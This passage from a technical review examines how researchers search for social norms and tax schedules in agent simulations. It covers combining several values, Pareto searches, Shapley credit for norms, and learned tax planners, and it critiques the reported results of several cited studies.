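Unemployment benefits were the only policy that reduced inequality by itself. They also cut the share of agents left with no money from 24% to 8%. The minimum income and housing policies appear to have increased inequality slightly, but a change of 3.5% is about as large as the ordinary variation between runs, so both increases may be due to chance.

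Together, the three non-discriminatory policies produced the lowest Gini index of all 64 combinations, 0.405, which was 18.8% below the result with no policies. The three discriminatory policies together raised the index by about a fifth. The highest index, 0.600, came from combining every policy except unemployment benefits.

Aguilera and colleagues take this as evidence that discrimination against poor people increases inequality. But their design can't separate the effect of discrimination from that of redistribution, because all three non-discriminatory policies give poor people money or a home, while the three discriminatory ones take away their money, home or freedom. A fine of 500 for sleeping on the street makes the poorest agents poorer whatever the reason for it. To isolate the effect of discrimination, the researchers would have to compare policies that transfer the same amount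 of money but treat poor people differently.

The study also assumes that everyone knows the rules and that the authorities apply them perfectly. It fixes the size of each benefit and fine, so the results show which policies to combine but not how large the benefits and fines should be. Choosing these amounts as well would require a search like the one for tax rates, but each simulation run would take much longer.

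A later study, *Agents Trusting Agents?* (Aguilera, Curto and colleagues, 2025), lets the agents learn from experience. It looks at access to health care for homeless people in Barcelona, who must register as residents with the help of social services before they can see a doctor. Many never register, often because they don't trust social workers. The study simulated 8 or 16 homeless people and 15 social workers, with and without the registration requirement. The homeless agents learned by trial and error how to recover from illness, and those with less trust were less inclined to ask for help.

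With the requirement in place, more agents ended up in hospital and public spending was higher. Much of the extra spending is explained by the model's costs, which are €1,000 for a hospital admission and €30 for a visit to the doctor. The behavioural data were synthetic, generated to match overall statistics on homelessness, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the results hold with different random seeds. They compared outcomes with and without one policy and did not search for a better one.

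## Handling several values and crediting each norm

Most designers care about more than one value, and norms tuned for one can do badly on another. Montes and Sierra tuned one tax code for equality and another for fairness, then scored each on the other value. The equality norms score −0.28 on fairness, while the fairness norms score 0.60 on equality. They call a set of values compatible to degree d under a norm set if the norm set scores at least d on every value. Equality and fairness are therefore compatible to degree 0.60 under the fairness norms, but only −0.28 under the equality norms.

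The negative score is less bad than it looks, because it means that about 36% of evaders finish in the poorest fifth, compared with about 20% when there are no norms. The equality norms improve both values compared with having no norms, but they miss most of the possible gain in fairness.

### One combined score

The simplest way to handle two values is to maximise a weighted average of their scores. The weights could come from people's own choices, as in the work of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues. Montes and Sierra wanted a more demanding score, which is high only if both values do well, so they multiplied the two:

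combined score = equality × fairness, with a minus sign in front if both are negative

Without the minus sign, a society that scored −0.5 on both values would get +0.25. They calculated the product for each run, averaged it over the runs, and searched for the norm set with the highest average, which was 0.66. The table compares this set with the others. The last row shows a "balanced" set that they found with a different criterion, explained below.

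| Norm set | Equality | Fairness | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 | −0.59 |
| Tuned for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| Tuned for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Tuned for the product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Balanced | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Under the product norms, an evader has only a 31% chance of being caught, but the fine rate is 77%. In every group except the poorest, a caught evader loses all or nearly all of its wealth. As under the fairness norms, almost no money flows into or out of the poorest group.

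The first two rows show a flaw in using the product. The equality norms score better than no norms on both values, yet their product is lower, because when one score is negative, raising the other makes the product more negative. This did no visible harm here, since the search reached norm sets with two positive scores, but it could send a search that starts from bad norms in the wrong direction. Rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying easily fixes this. The product then rises from 0.14 with no norms to 0.35 with the equality norms.

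Economic simulations usually avoid the problem by multiplying quantities that can't be negative. The government in *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026), for example, maximises production times one minus the Gini index. Even so, the ranking of tax schedules depends on which welfare function is used, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

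### Protecting the worst-served value

Multiplication lets a high score on one value make up for a lower score on the other. A designer who doesn't want this can maximise the lowest score instead:

N‡ = arg max over N of [ the lowest alignment of N on any value ]

Montes and Sierra ran the same genetic algorithm with this target and found the balanced norm set, which scores 0.74 on both values. They admit it is not much of an improvement on the product norms. It scores 0.03 higher on equality and 0.14 lower on fairness.

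Under the balanced norms, the agents also split into two groups, one with more than 50 units of wealth and one with less, and all the evaders are in the poorer group. Many people would call this a class system, but neither of the two equal scores reflects it. The range of wealth within each group is narrow enough to keep the Gini index fairly low.

Maximising the lowest score ignores the other scores, so it ranks 0.74 and 0.74 equal to 0.74 and 0.90. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses a compromise called the generalized Gini welfare function, which sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the product norms get 0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.76 and the balanced norms get 0.74. The balanced norms score higher only if the weight on the lower score is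 above about 0.82.

Judging by the rounded scores, a weighted average of equality and fairness with fixed weights would rank the balanced norms first only if equality counted between about 4.7 and 4.9 times as much as fairness. A designer who tries only a few weights could easily miss such a compromise.

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) focuses on the worst-off agent rather than the worst-served value, following the philosopher John Rawls. In two simulated harvesting settings, agents that considered whoever was worst off developed norms that helped the least advantaged, and their societies had higher overall welfare than societies of agents that did not. The balanced tax norms do not offer the poorest agent this protection, because neither equality nor fairness measures how poor that agent is.

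### Averaging first or last

The balanced search averages each value's score over all the runs and then takes the lower average. It could instead take the lower score in each run and then average those. Montes and Sierra point out that these are different targets, and the figures in the table show how much they can differ.

Suppose a designer draws lots and imposes the product norms with a probability of 88% and the equality norms with a probability of 12%. The average scores are then

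- equality: 0.88 × 0.71 + 0.12 × 0.95 = 0.74
- fairness: 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × (−0.28) = 0.74

Judged by the lower of its two average scores, this lottery is as good as the balanced norms. But no society would score 0.74 on both values. It would have either the product norms, with a lower score of about 0.71, or the equality norms, with a lower score of about −0.28. The average of the lower scores is at most 0.88 × 0.71 + 0.12 × (−0.28) = 0.59. In general, the average of the minimum never exceeds the minimum of the averages.

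Researchers who study learning with several objectives call averaging the returns before combining them "scalarised expected returns", and combining them before averaging "expected scalarised returns". *AETDICE* (2026) and *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) explain that this choice can change which behaviour is best when the combining formula is non-linear, such as a product or a minimum. The choice makes no difference with a weighted average.

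*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends averaging each value across repetitions before combining the values if people benefit from many repetitions, and combining them first if people live through only one. A delivery company that runs the same norms every day can average first, because a bad day for safety and a bad day for speed can balance out. A country introduces a tax code once, so combining first suits it better. The product search combined first and the balanced search averaged first, so their results differ partly because of the formula and partly because of this order.

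### Searching for all the trade-offs

All these criteria require the designer to decide how to trade off values before seeing what is possible. A Pareto search lets the designer decide afterwards. One norm set dominates another if it scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the norm sets that no other set dominates. In the table, all four tuned norm sets dominate having no norms, but none of the four dominates another.

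Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, applied this idea to the tax society with a system called NOVA. They first tested it with two values, equality and fairness, then added three values that each belong to one group: a large share of total wealth for the richest fifth, a large gain from the common fund for the fourth group, and a low tax rate for the poorest.

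They compared four genetic algorithms, which mostly differ in how they rank candidates when there is no single score. NSGA-II, for instance, puts the norm sets that no other set dominates in a top layer, then repeats this with the rest to form the next layer. Within a layer, it prefers norm sets that are unlike their neighbours, so the population spreads along the front. MOEA/DD also breaks the problem into many smaller ones that each aim at a different part of the front. Each algorithm ran 30 times for 500 generations, with a population of up to 100 for two values and 210 for five.

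Each run produces a whole set of solutions, so Riad and colleagues used two measures to compare sets. The first, hypervolume, is the area (or, with more than two values, the volume) between the solutions and the worst point that any algorithm found, so a larger figure is better. Suppose one solution is 0.6 above the worst point on equality and 0.9 above it on fairness, and another is 0.9 and 0.5 above it. Together they cover 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.69. The second measure, IGD+, takes each point on the best front known from all the runs, finds how far the nearest solution falls short of it, and averages these distances, so a smaller figure is better.

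| Algorithm | Hypervolume, 2 values | IGD+, 2 values | Hypervolume, 5 values | IGD+, 5 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.904 | 0.056 | 0.322 | 0.109 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 | 0.097 | 0.343 | 0.076 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 | 0.103 | 0.386 | 0.039 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.031 | 1.243 | 0.378 | 0.086 |

NSGA-II had the best averages with two values, although SPEA2 and MOEA/DD were statistically tied with it on hypervolume. With five values, MOEA/DD was best and NSGA-II had the lowest hypervolume. MOMBI2 failed almost completely on the easier two-value problem but did well on the harder five-value one. An algorithm's performance with two values is therefore a poor predictor of its performance with five.

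A norm set on the Pareto front can still be unacceptable. In an earlier version of the paper, Riad and colleagues list the norm set that most benefits the richest fifth. That group ends up with 99.9% of all wealth, while the poorest group pays a tax of 98%. No other norm set dominates this one, because any alternative would leave the richest with slightly less.

Someone therefore has to choose a norm set from the front, and in NOVA the agents do this by voting. Each of the 200 agents picks one adjustable quantity at random, such as the share of the fund that goes to its own group. It gives this quantity a weight of, say, 0.8, splits the remaining 0.2 among the other quantities, and votes for the norm set with the highest weighted total. The norm set with the most votes wins.

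This represents the agents' values poorly, because they vote on rates rather than on how well each norm set serves what they care about, and their priorities are random. Under the rule as Riad and colleagues write it, an agent that prioritises its own group's tax rate votes for the highest tax. With five values, the winning norms tax the poorest group at 71%, more than any other group, although a low rate for that group was one of the five values. Having agents vote on the value scores would be an obvious improvement.

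### Does NOVA beat the earlier results?

Riad and colleagues say that NOVA achieved better results than Montes and Sierra while serving two values at once. They compared it only with the norm sets from 2021, which each aimed at a single value. The table adds the two compromises from 2022, along with two figures that matter for the comparison:

| Norm set | Equality | Fairness | Catch rate | Sum of fund shares |
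|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | 44% | 100% |
| Tuned for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 45% | 100% |
| Tuned for the product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 31% | 100% |
| Balanced | 0.74 | 0.74 | 45% | 100% |
| NOVA, first set | 0.86 | 0.80 | 92% | 276% |
| NOVA, second set | 0.93 | 0 | 99.9% | 269% |

NOVA's first set would be an advance, since it dominates the balanced norms and has a higher product than the product norms. The second set isn't an advance, because the equality norms have a higher equality score and, in NOVA's own comparison, the same fairness of 0.

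But both NOVA sets break the rules of the simulation. Riad and colleagues state that the shares of the fund must add up to 100% and that the catch rate can't exceed 50%. The five-value winner also breaks both rules, with shares that add up to 372% and a catch rate of 96%.

Rescaling might explain the shares. If the program divided each share by their total, only the ratios would matter, and the first set would become 19%, 25%, 17%, 19% and 20%. But the paper doesn't mention this step, and it doesn't fit the five-value result, in which the fourth group gains 1.05 times the fund. With rescaled shares, no group could gain more than about 0.28 times the fund in a round.

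A rough calculation suggests that the catch rates are actual probabilities rather than percentages of the permitted range, in which case 92% would mean 46%. Under NOVA's first set, law-abiding agents pay around 60% of their wealth each round, and the groups receive fairly similar payouts. A caught evader loses about 90% and lands near the bottom, while one that escapes keeps everything and lands near the top. The share of evaders in the poorest fifth should therefore be close to the catch rate. A rate of 92% implies a fairness score of about 0.83, close to the reported 0.80, while a rate of 46% implies about −0.08.

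NOVA's best compromise seems to depend on catching evaders about twice as often as the rules allow. The Montes and Sierra search was bound by that limit, so the comparison isn't fair.

The ranking of the four algorithms is doubtful too. The earlier version by Riad and colleagues, from May 2023, lists fairness scores of up to 7 on a scale that ends at 1. The later version's fairness scores are within the scale, but its hypervolume and IGD+ figures are the same to six decimal places, so they probably come from the faulty scores. A Pareto search is still a sensible way to handle several values, but this experiment doesn't show that it finds better norms.

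### Newer approaches to several values

Later work deals more with agents that learn. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, design incentives that lead learning agents to respect several values in an order of priority. The agents' behaviour changes with the order. They also measure how the computation required grows with the number of values.

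Siddique and colleagues train a single network that works for many weightings, so a user can choose a trade-off after training. They prove that for a class of formulas that includes the generalized Gini function, some weighted average would also select each fair solution. They also show that randomising between actions can make the average results fairer, much as the lottery over tax codes did.

A good compromise may be impossible to implement. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) considers a regulator who maximises a weighted sum of agents' payoffs. The target always lies on the Pareto front of the unregulated system, but sometimes no incentives can both balance the budget and make the target a Nash equilibrium. A designer should therefore look for trade-offs only among outcomes that the available norms can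 produce, as the tax searches do.

*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* treats combining values and resolving conflicts between norms as separate steps, because the first doesn't accomplish the second. An agent may weigh privacy against safety well and still face one norm that requires it to share a record and another that forbids sharing it. The paper resolves such conflicts by adding rules about which norm overrides which, until at least one action is acceptable.

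### How much each norm contributes

A designer with a good norm set will want to know which norms make it work. Montes and Sierra answer this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It adds the norms one at a time, records how much each one changes the alignment, and averages the changes over every possible order. For a set N of n norms, the credit for norm i is

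φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ alignment(S with i) − alignment(S) ]

where S runs over every subset of N that leaves out norm i, and |S| is the number of norms in it.

Suppose a norm set consists of a detection rate and a fine, and the alignment is 0 without them. Detection alone raises it to 0.1, because caught evaders pay their tax. A fine alone changes nothing, because the authorities never catch anyone. Together they raise it to 0.5. If detection comes first, it adds 0.1 and the fine adds 0.4. If the fine comes first, it adds 0 and detection adds 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives detection a credit of 0.3 and the fine a credit of 0.2.

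To calculate this, the designer has to define what it means for a norm to be absent, because a tax code always has some rate, even if it is zero. Montes and Sierra use the do-nothing norm set as their baseline, with each group getting an equal share of the (empty) fund. To remove a norm, they set its quantities back to the baseline. The credits then add up to the gain in alignment over the baseline, not to the alignment itself. For equality, this gain is 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61.

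| Norm | Credit for equality | Credit for fairness | Credit for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Total | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |

Each column describes the norm set tuned for that score. The total for the product should be 0.66 − (−0.22) = 0.88, and the reported total differs by more than rounding can explain. Perhaps the 0.66 estimate was high by chance and the search kept it. The norm set's separate scores, 0.71 and 0.88, multiply to only 0.62, which would fit a total of about 0.83.

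For equality, the tax rates get 82% of the credit, which Montes and Sierra see as support for their view that the wealth gap shrinks when the authorities collect the taxes. However, the 82% also includes credit for the payouts, because removing the taxes empties the fund. Removing the norm on shares doesn't stop the payouts and only replaces the tuned shares with equal ones. The 0.03 for that norm shows that the tuned shares are barely better than equal ones, but it doesn't measure how much the payouts matter.

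For fairness, the shares of the fund earn about as much credit as detection and fines, although they affect law-abiding agents too.

### When a credit of zero is misleading

The tax rates get no credit in the product norms, but dropping them would bring the score back down to −0.22 if the fine is a percentage of the tax, as the earlier calculations assumed. Without taxes there is nothing to evade, fine or pay out. The credit is zero because large effects cancel out. Adding taxes raises the score by more than 0.8 when the other norms are already in place, but lowers it when there is no detection, because the evaders get rich.

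Montes and Sierra call a norm null if adding it never changes the alignment, whichever other norms are present. Every null norm has zero credit, but a norm with zero credit is certain to be null only if the norm set is monotone, meaning that adding a norm never lowers the alignment. They checked for monotonicity by brute force, which for four norms means testing all 32 ways to add one norm to one of the 16 subsets.

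Only the equality norms passed. The fairness and product norms both failed because they impose taxes without detecting evasion, which rewards evaders. The product norms also failed because raising equality lowers the product score whenever fairness is negative.

This rules out starting from the baseline and tuning one norm at a time. When the goal is fairness, changing the taxes first lowers the score. Changing detection, fines or shares first has no effect, because there are no taxes yet, even though the four norms together raise the score by 1.52. Tuning one norm at a time works only if the best norm set is monotone, which nobody can know before finding that set.

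Even in a monotone set, a norm with a small credit can have an effect too large to ignore. Montes and Sierra describe every equality norm except the tax rates as null or close to it. But detection adds nothing in the half of the orders where it comes before the taxes, so its credit of 0.07 means it adds an average of 2 × 0.07 = 0.14 to the equality score once taxes are in place.

### What a designer should do with these figures

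Before dropping a norm that has a low credit, a designer should run the simulation again with only that norm removed from the complete set. This directly measures the effect of dropping it and takes one new estimate, whereas Shapley values for n norms take 2ⁿ. In the equality norms, the tuned shares are a good candidate for removal. If equal shares do almost as well, using them instead makes the tax code easier to explain and leaves four fewer quantities to adjust in the next search.

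A norm's high credit can also be a reason to revise the design. When the shares of the fund contribute as much as detection to punishing evaders, the designer should check how those shares affect everyone else. The designer could add the wealth of the poorest law-abiding agents as a third value and search again.

When values conflict, it is best to compute several compromises, compare each with having no norms, and look at the resulting societies as well as their scores. In the tax example, I expect most people would prefer the product norms to the balanced ones after seeing the two wealth distributions, even though the balanced norms better protect the worst-served value.

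## Setting taxes for agents that learn to respond

Unlike the agents in Montes and Sierra's society, real taxpayers may respond to high rates by working less, shifting income to another year or evading. A designer who expects this has a two-level problem, because nobody can score a tax schedule properly until the agents have adapted to it. The task becomes

N* = arg max over N of score(N, b(N))

where b(N) is the behaviour that agents settle into under the norm set N. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and the followers respond.

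### Why tuning against fixed behaviour fails

Suppose a group of workers would earn 100 coins a year without taxes, and earns 100 × (1 − t) when a flat tax takes a share t of their income. The current rate is 20%, so they earn 80 coins and pay 16. The designer wants to raise as much money as possible for redistribution, and assumes that the workers will earn 80 coins at any rate:

| Tax rate | Predicted revenue | Actual income | Actual revenue |
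|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 80 | 16 |
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The designer would choose a 100% tax and collect nothing, although the best rate is 50%. More data from years with a 20% tax won't help, since it doesn't show what workers do at other rates. This is an example of the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns observed under one policy may not hold under another.

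In simple cases the designer can calculate how agents will respond to a tax. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of two roads to the same place. One costs each driver 1, and the other costs x, the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never worse, so all the drivers take it, at a cost of 1 each. If they split evenly, the average cost would be 0.75. Better learning wouldn't lead them to that split, because each driver is already making the best choice available. A toll equal to x raises the cost of the second road to 2x, and drivers then spread out until 2x = 1, which is the even split.

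### The Saez formula

For income tax, the best-known calculation is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal rate τ, the tax on the next coin earned, at each income z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z) × e(z))

- G(z) is how much the designer values an extra coin for people who earn more than z, compared with a coin shared among everyone.
- α(z) is z × f(z) / (1 − F(z)), where f(z) is the density of people earning around z and 1 − F(z) is the share earning more.
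- e(z) is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra coin rises by 1%. In the example above it is 1.

The formula balances two effects of a slightly higher rate at income z. Everyone who earns more than z pays a little extra, and each coin moved from them to the whole population is worth 1 − G to the designer. But people who earn about z now keep less of each extra coin, so they earn less, and the designer loses the tax on the income they no longer earn. At the best rate, the gain equals the loss. If G is 0.4, α is 2 and e is 0.5, the best rate is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1) = 37.5%. If people are twice as sensitive to taxes, with e = 1, it falls to 23%.

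The designer needs to know only the income distribution and the elasticity, not anyone's preferences between work and leisure. However, the elasticity is hard to estimate, and the formula assumes a single tax period in which one person's response doesn't affect anyone else's income.

### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) dropped these assumptions and had both the taxpayers and the tax authority learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earn more. The work is now mainly a historical starting point, but later studies still borrow its design.

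Four simulated workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. The least skilled worker earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled earns 22.2. A worker's reward rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with effort. Without being assigned jobs, the less skilled workers learned to gather materials and sell them to the best builder.

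A run has ten tax periods. At the start of each period, a planner sets the rates for seven income brackets, and at the end of the period the program shares the revenue equally. The planner can see what workers own but not how skilled they are. It maximises equality × productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins and equality is one minus the Gini index, rescaled so that it is 0 when one worker owns everything.

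Training was unstable because the planner and the workers learned at the same time. Changes in the taxes altered which actions benefited the workers, and their responses altered which taxes worked. Early in training, the planner also set nearly random rates, and a worker that lost most of its income to a random tax could learn not to build houses. Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained the workers without taxes. They then introduced taxes with a maximum rate that rose gradually from 10% to 100%, and added a bonus, called entropy regularisation, that kept the planner from settling on one schedule too soon.

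The planner's learned taxes scored 16% higher on equality × productivity than the Saez formula, the best alternative. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. The formula mostly set lower rates on higher incomes. The planner set a higher top rate than the formula and gave larger net subsidies to the poorest workers, but its overall schedule followed no simple pattern.

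A revised version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), checked the planner against the formula in an economy with one tax period and no trade, where the formula's assumptions hold. The planner learned nearly the same rates. In the trading economy it outperformed the formula, even though the researchers used whichever elasticity worked best for the formula. With four workers, the planner's advantage was 12% on equality × productivity and 8% on a sum of utilities that gave poorer workers more weight. With ten workers, it shrank to 8.6% and 2%.

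Trade explains much of the difference. A higher tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins applied directly only to the best builder, who then bought fewer materials. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the two least skilled workers, who earned far below that bracket. The formula does not account for these indirect effects. A standard regression put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula produced the best results with a value of about 3. In the earlier example, with G = 0.4 and α = 2, using the higher elasticity would cut the tax rate from 26% to 9%.

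### Tax gaming and a test with people

The workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 coins in total, while one who earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays 40 + 20 = 60. This trick works only when higher incomes face lower rates, and the 2021 study did not find it under the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income. The planner's schedule scored best despite the gaming. A designer could remove the opportunity by taxing average income over several periods.

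In the 2020 study, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned schedule on people, who played a version of the game online for real money. They dropped 14 episodes with very low output and analysed the remaining 111. On equality × productivity, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez and US schedules, and only its advantage over no taxes was statistically significant. On a sum of utilities weighted towards the poorest players, it scored higher than all three alternatives.

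The results with human players support the method less strongly than the simulations do. The researchers couldn't build a trading interface that people found usable, so they removed trade, which was the main reason the planner had outperformed the formula. They also had to divide the bracket limits by three because people produced less than the simulated workers. Players often blocked one another's access to materials, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

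The ranking of tax schedules in the simulations also depended on the welfare function. According to Zheng and colleagues, the Saez taxes always beat the US schedule on the weighted sum of utilities but often lost to it on equality × productivity. A designer should therefore choose the welfare function before comparing schedules, or at least report results under several.

### Calculating how agents will learn

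The planner in the AI Economist learns by trial and error, which causes a problem with timing. Agents respond to an incentive only after they have learned from it, so the planner's reward today reflects the incentives it set earlier. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate how a change in the incentive will change what the agents learn:

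effect of the incentive on the score = (effect of the incentive on the agents' next behaviour) × (effect of that behaviour on the score)

In the four-player token game, a player loses 0.6 by contributing a token, while the group gains 0.6 overall. Suppose the planner pays a subsidy of s per contributed token, and after each round a player changes their contribution by 5 × (s − 0.6) tokens. With a subsidy of 0.3, the player contributes 1.5 fewer tokens in the next round, and with 0.4, 1 fewer. The extra 0.1 saves half a token, which is worth 0.3 to the group before counting the cost of the subsidy. The planner should therefore raise the subsidy further, but one that learns by trial and error may conclude that subsidies don't work, because contributions fall in both cases.

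The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The agents act under the current incentives and update their behaviour.
2. The updated agents act again, and the designer scores the result.
3. The designer works backwards through the agents' update to find which change in the incentives would have raised that score, and makes a small change in that direction.

Researchers call the quantity in the last step a meta-gradient, because it is the gradient of one learning process taken through another.

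Yang and colleagues tested this on a game in which five agents want to leave a room. Leaving is worth 10, but the door opens only if two agents stay behind and pull a lever, losing 1 each. A designer does best by paying those two just over 1 each, for a net total of about 30 − 2 − 2 = 26. The meta-gradient method reached this total. An ordinary reinforcement-learning planner succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the random seed the researchers had used to tune its settings. Payments below 1 have no visible effect in this game, so the planner gets no signal to increase them.

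They also tested their method in the trading economy, where it again beat their reconstruction of the AI Economist's planner. It scored higher than the US schedule by raising productivity, although equality was lower. The reconstructed planner never overtook the US schedule, even when they introduced taxes gradually, a step they suspect was hard to tune. This suggests that the AI Economist's original result depends on careful tuning, but doesn't refute it, because the map and settings were different.

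The meta-gradient method also had problems. When Yang and colleagues started with workers trained without taxes, it quickly imposed heavy taxes on skilled workers, which made incomes almost equal. Social welfare shot up because the workers had not yet reacted. Then they stopped working as hard and productivity collapsed. Productivity recovered after the method eventually lowered some of the rates. The Lucas critique applies here too, probably because the algorithm accounts for only one learning step ahead. In one of the four runs, welfare also dropped abruptly late in training.

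The basic method needs access to the agents' internal parameters. For designers who lack it, Yang and colleagues suggest training a model to imitate each agent and using that model instead. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) continues this work with a two-level method for independent agents and an analysis of its convergence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that, in practice, reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any warning sign. Repeated searches are therefore as important here as with genetic algorithms.

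### Language models as planners and workers

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained networks with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that plays both the planner and 100 workers. The model's weights stay fixed during the simulation. For each decision, the program prompts the model with a text description of the situation and a list of the most successful past decisions.

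Each worker has an age, an occupation, a short biography and a skill level drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data. Workers choose how many hours to work each week, from 0 to 100. Once per tax year, the planner can raise or lower the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. It tries to maximize the sum of workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income so that the poor count more.

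A tax year lasts 128 steps, because the planner has to wait for the workers to adapt. Karten and colleagues tested other lengths:

| Steps in a tax year | Share of the best possible welfare |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

Workers' utility stopped changing about 120 steps after a new tax schedule, which explains why tax years longer than 128 steps brought no improvement. When tax years are very short, the planner evaluates each schedule using behaviour left over from earlier ones. Designers who tune norms on a live system can check for this by measuring how long agents take to settle after a change.

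In the main experiment, workers were less happy if they considered the taxes unfair to someone like them. The planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over the US federal schedule, while the Saez benchmark raised it by 114%. The benchmark scored higher in both of the paper's comparisons, although the abstract describes the planner as an improvement on Saez solutions. The planner came within 10% to 35% of the benchmark.

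The name "Saez" is a little misleading in the main experiment, because the tax rates there didn't come from Saez's formula. Karten and colleagues couldn't estimate a single elasticity for seven brackets, so they tried small changes to the rates and kept the best result. They did use the formula in the second experiment, which had three brackets and purely rational workers. There, they estimated how income responded to small tax changes in each bracket and solved for the best rates.

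The formula has an advantage there because the simulation fits its assumptions. Workers don't trade, so one worker's response doesn't change another's wage, and each maximises a standard utility function. The formula uses this structure directly, while the planner has to learn good rates from a limited number of tax years. In the AI Economist's trading economy, where the assumptions don't hold, the learned planner outperformed the formula.

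The researchers also started the Saez benchmark from the language model's schedule. An elasticity measured near a poor schedule may be wrong near a good one, and Karten and colleagues argue that the formula wouldn't have found the solution without this starting point. The two methods therefore work well together, with a broad search finding a promising region and the formula or a local search refining the rates. Newer language models might need less refinement, but a local search can still check their answer and takes little compute.

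*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to set taxes, in a simulated economy with 50 households over 120 months. A separate language model call represents each household, which decides how much to work and spend and reviews its past decisions every quarter. Wages, prices and interest rates respond to these choices. The score is again equality × productivity, but productivity here is the households' average wealth.

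For the first 40 months, TaxAgent did no better than the Saez or US schedules. It then outperformed them until the end, and the result held with a second language model in the government's role. Wang and colleagues credit its flexibility, since it accepted less equality when production fell sharply and restored equality later. The Saez taxes kept inflation lowest, while TaxAgent's inflation was stable at around 8%. Many governments would consider that far too high, but the score doesn't include inflation.

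The two simulations also produced different results about how taxes affect productivity. Having no taxes always led to the highest productivity in the AI Economist, but it led to low productivity and unemployment above 10% in TaxAgent. The simulations measure productivity differently, and their economies also differ, since household spending drives wages and prices in TaxAgent. Both effects could occur in reality. But a planner trained in one of these economies would learn the wrong effect of taxes for the other, and a high score in either can't show which economy is closer to the real one.

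### Training on how people actually play

Karten and colleagues matched their simulated workers' incomes to census data, but that doesn't ensure that the workers respond to taxes as people would. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) stress this limit of simulations in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of learned economic policies. One of Karten and colleagues' example workers is an entrepreneur whose biography states that higher taxes feel like a punishment for success, so such a worker's response depends partly on what the researchers wrote.

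Another approach is to learn the agents' behaviour from records of real people. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, using the four-player token game with the same multiplier of 1.6. The rules varied in how they divided the pool, and in most versions one player started each round with more tokens than the others.

The researchers collected games from thousands of online players and trained neural networks to play and vote as those people did. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the division rule that won the most votes from these imitations. New groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The researchers added the new data and repeated the process.

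The table compares three rules. In the example, one player has 10 tokens and contributes 5, while the other three have 2 each and contribute everything. The pool of 11 tokens grows to 17.6.

| Rival rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets | Votes for the learned rule over this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to tokens contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
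| In proportion to the fraction of one's tokens contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The third rule rewards poor players for giving what they can, but the rich player puts in 5 tokens and gets back only half that amount. The learned rule is similar, except that players who contribute less than about half of their tokens get almost nothing back. The learned rule was more popular overall, but when the starting amounts were most unequal, the vote didn't clearly favor either rule.

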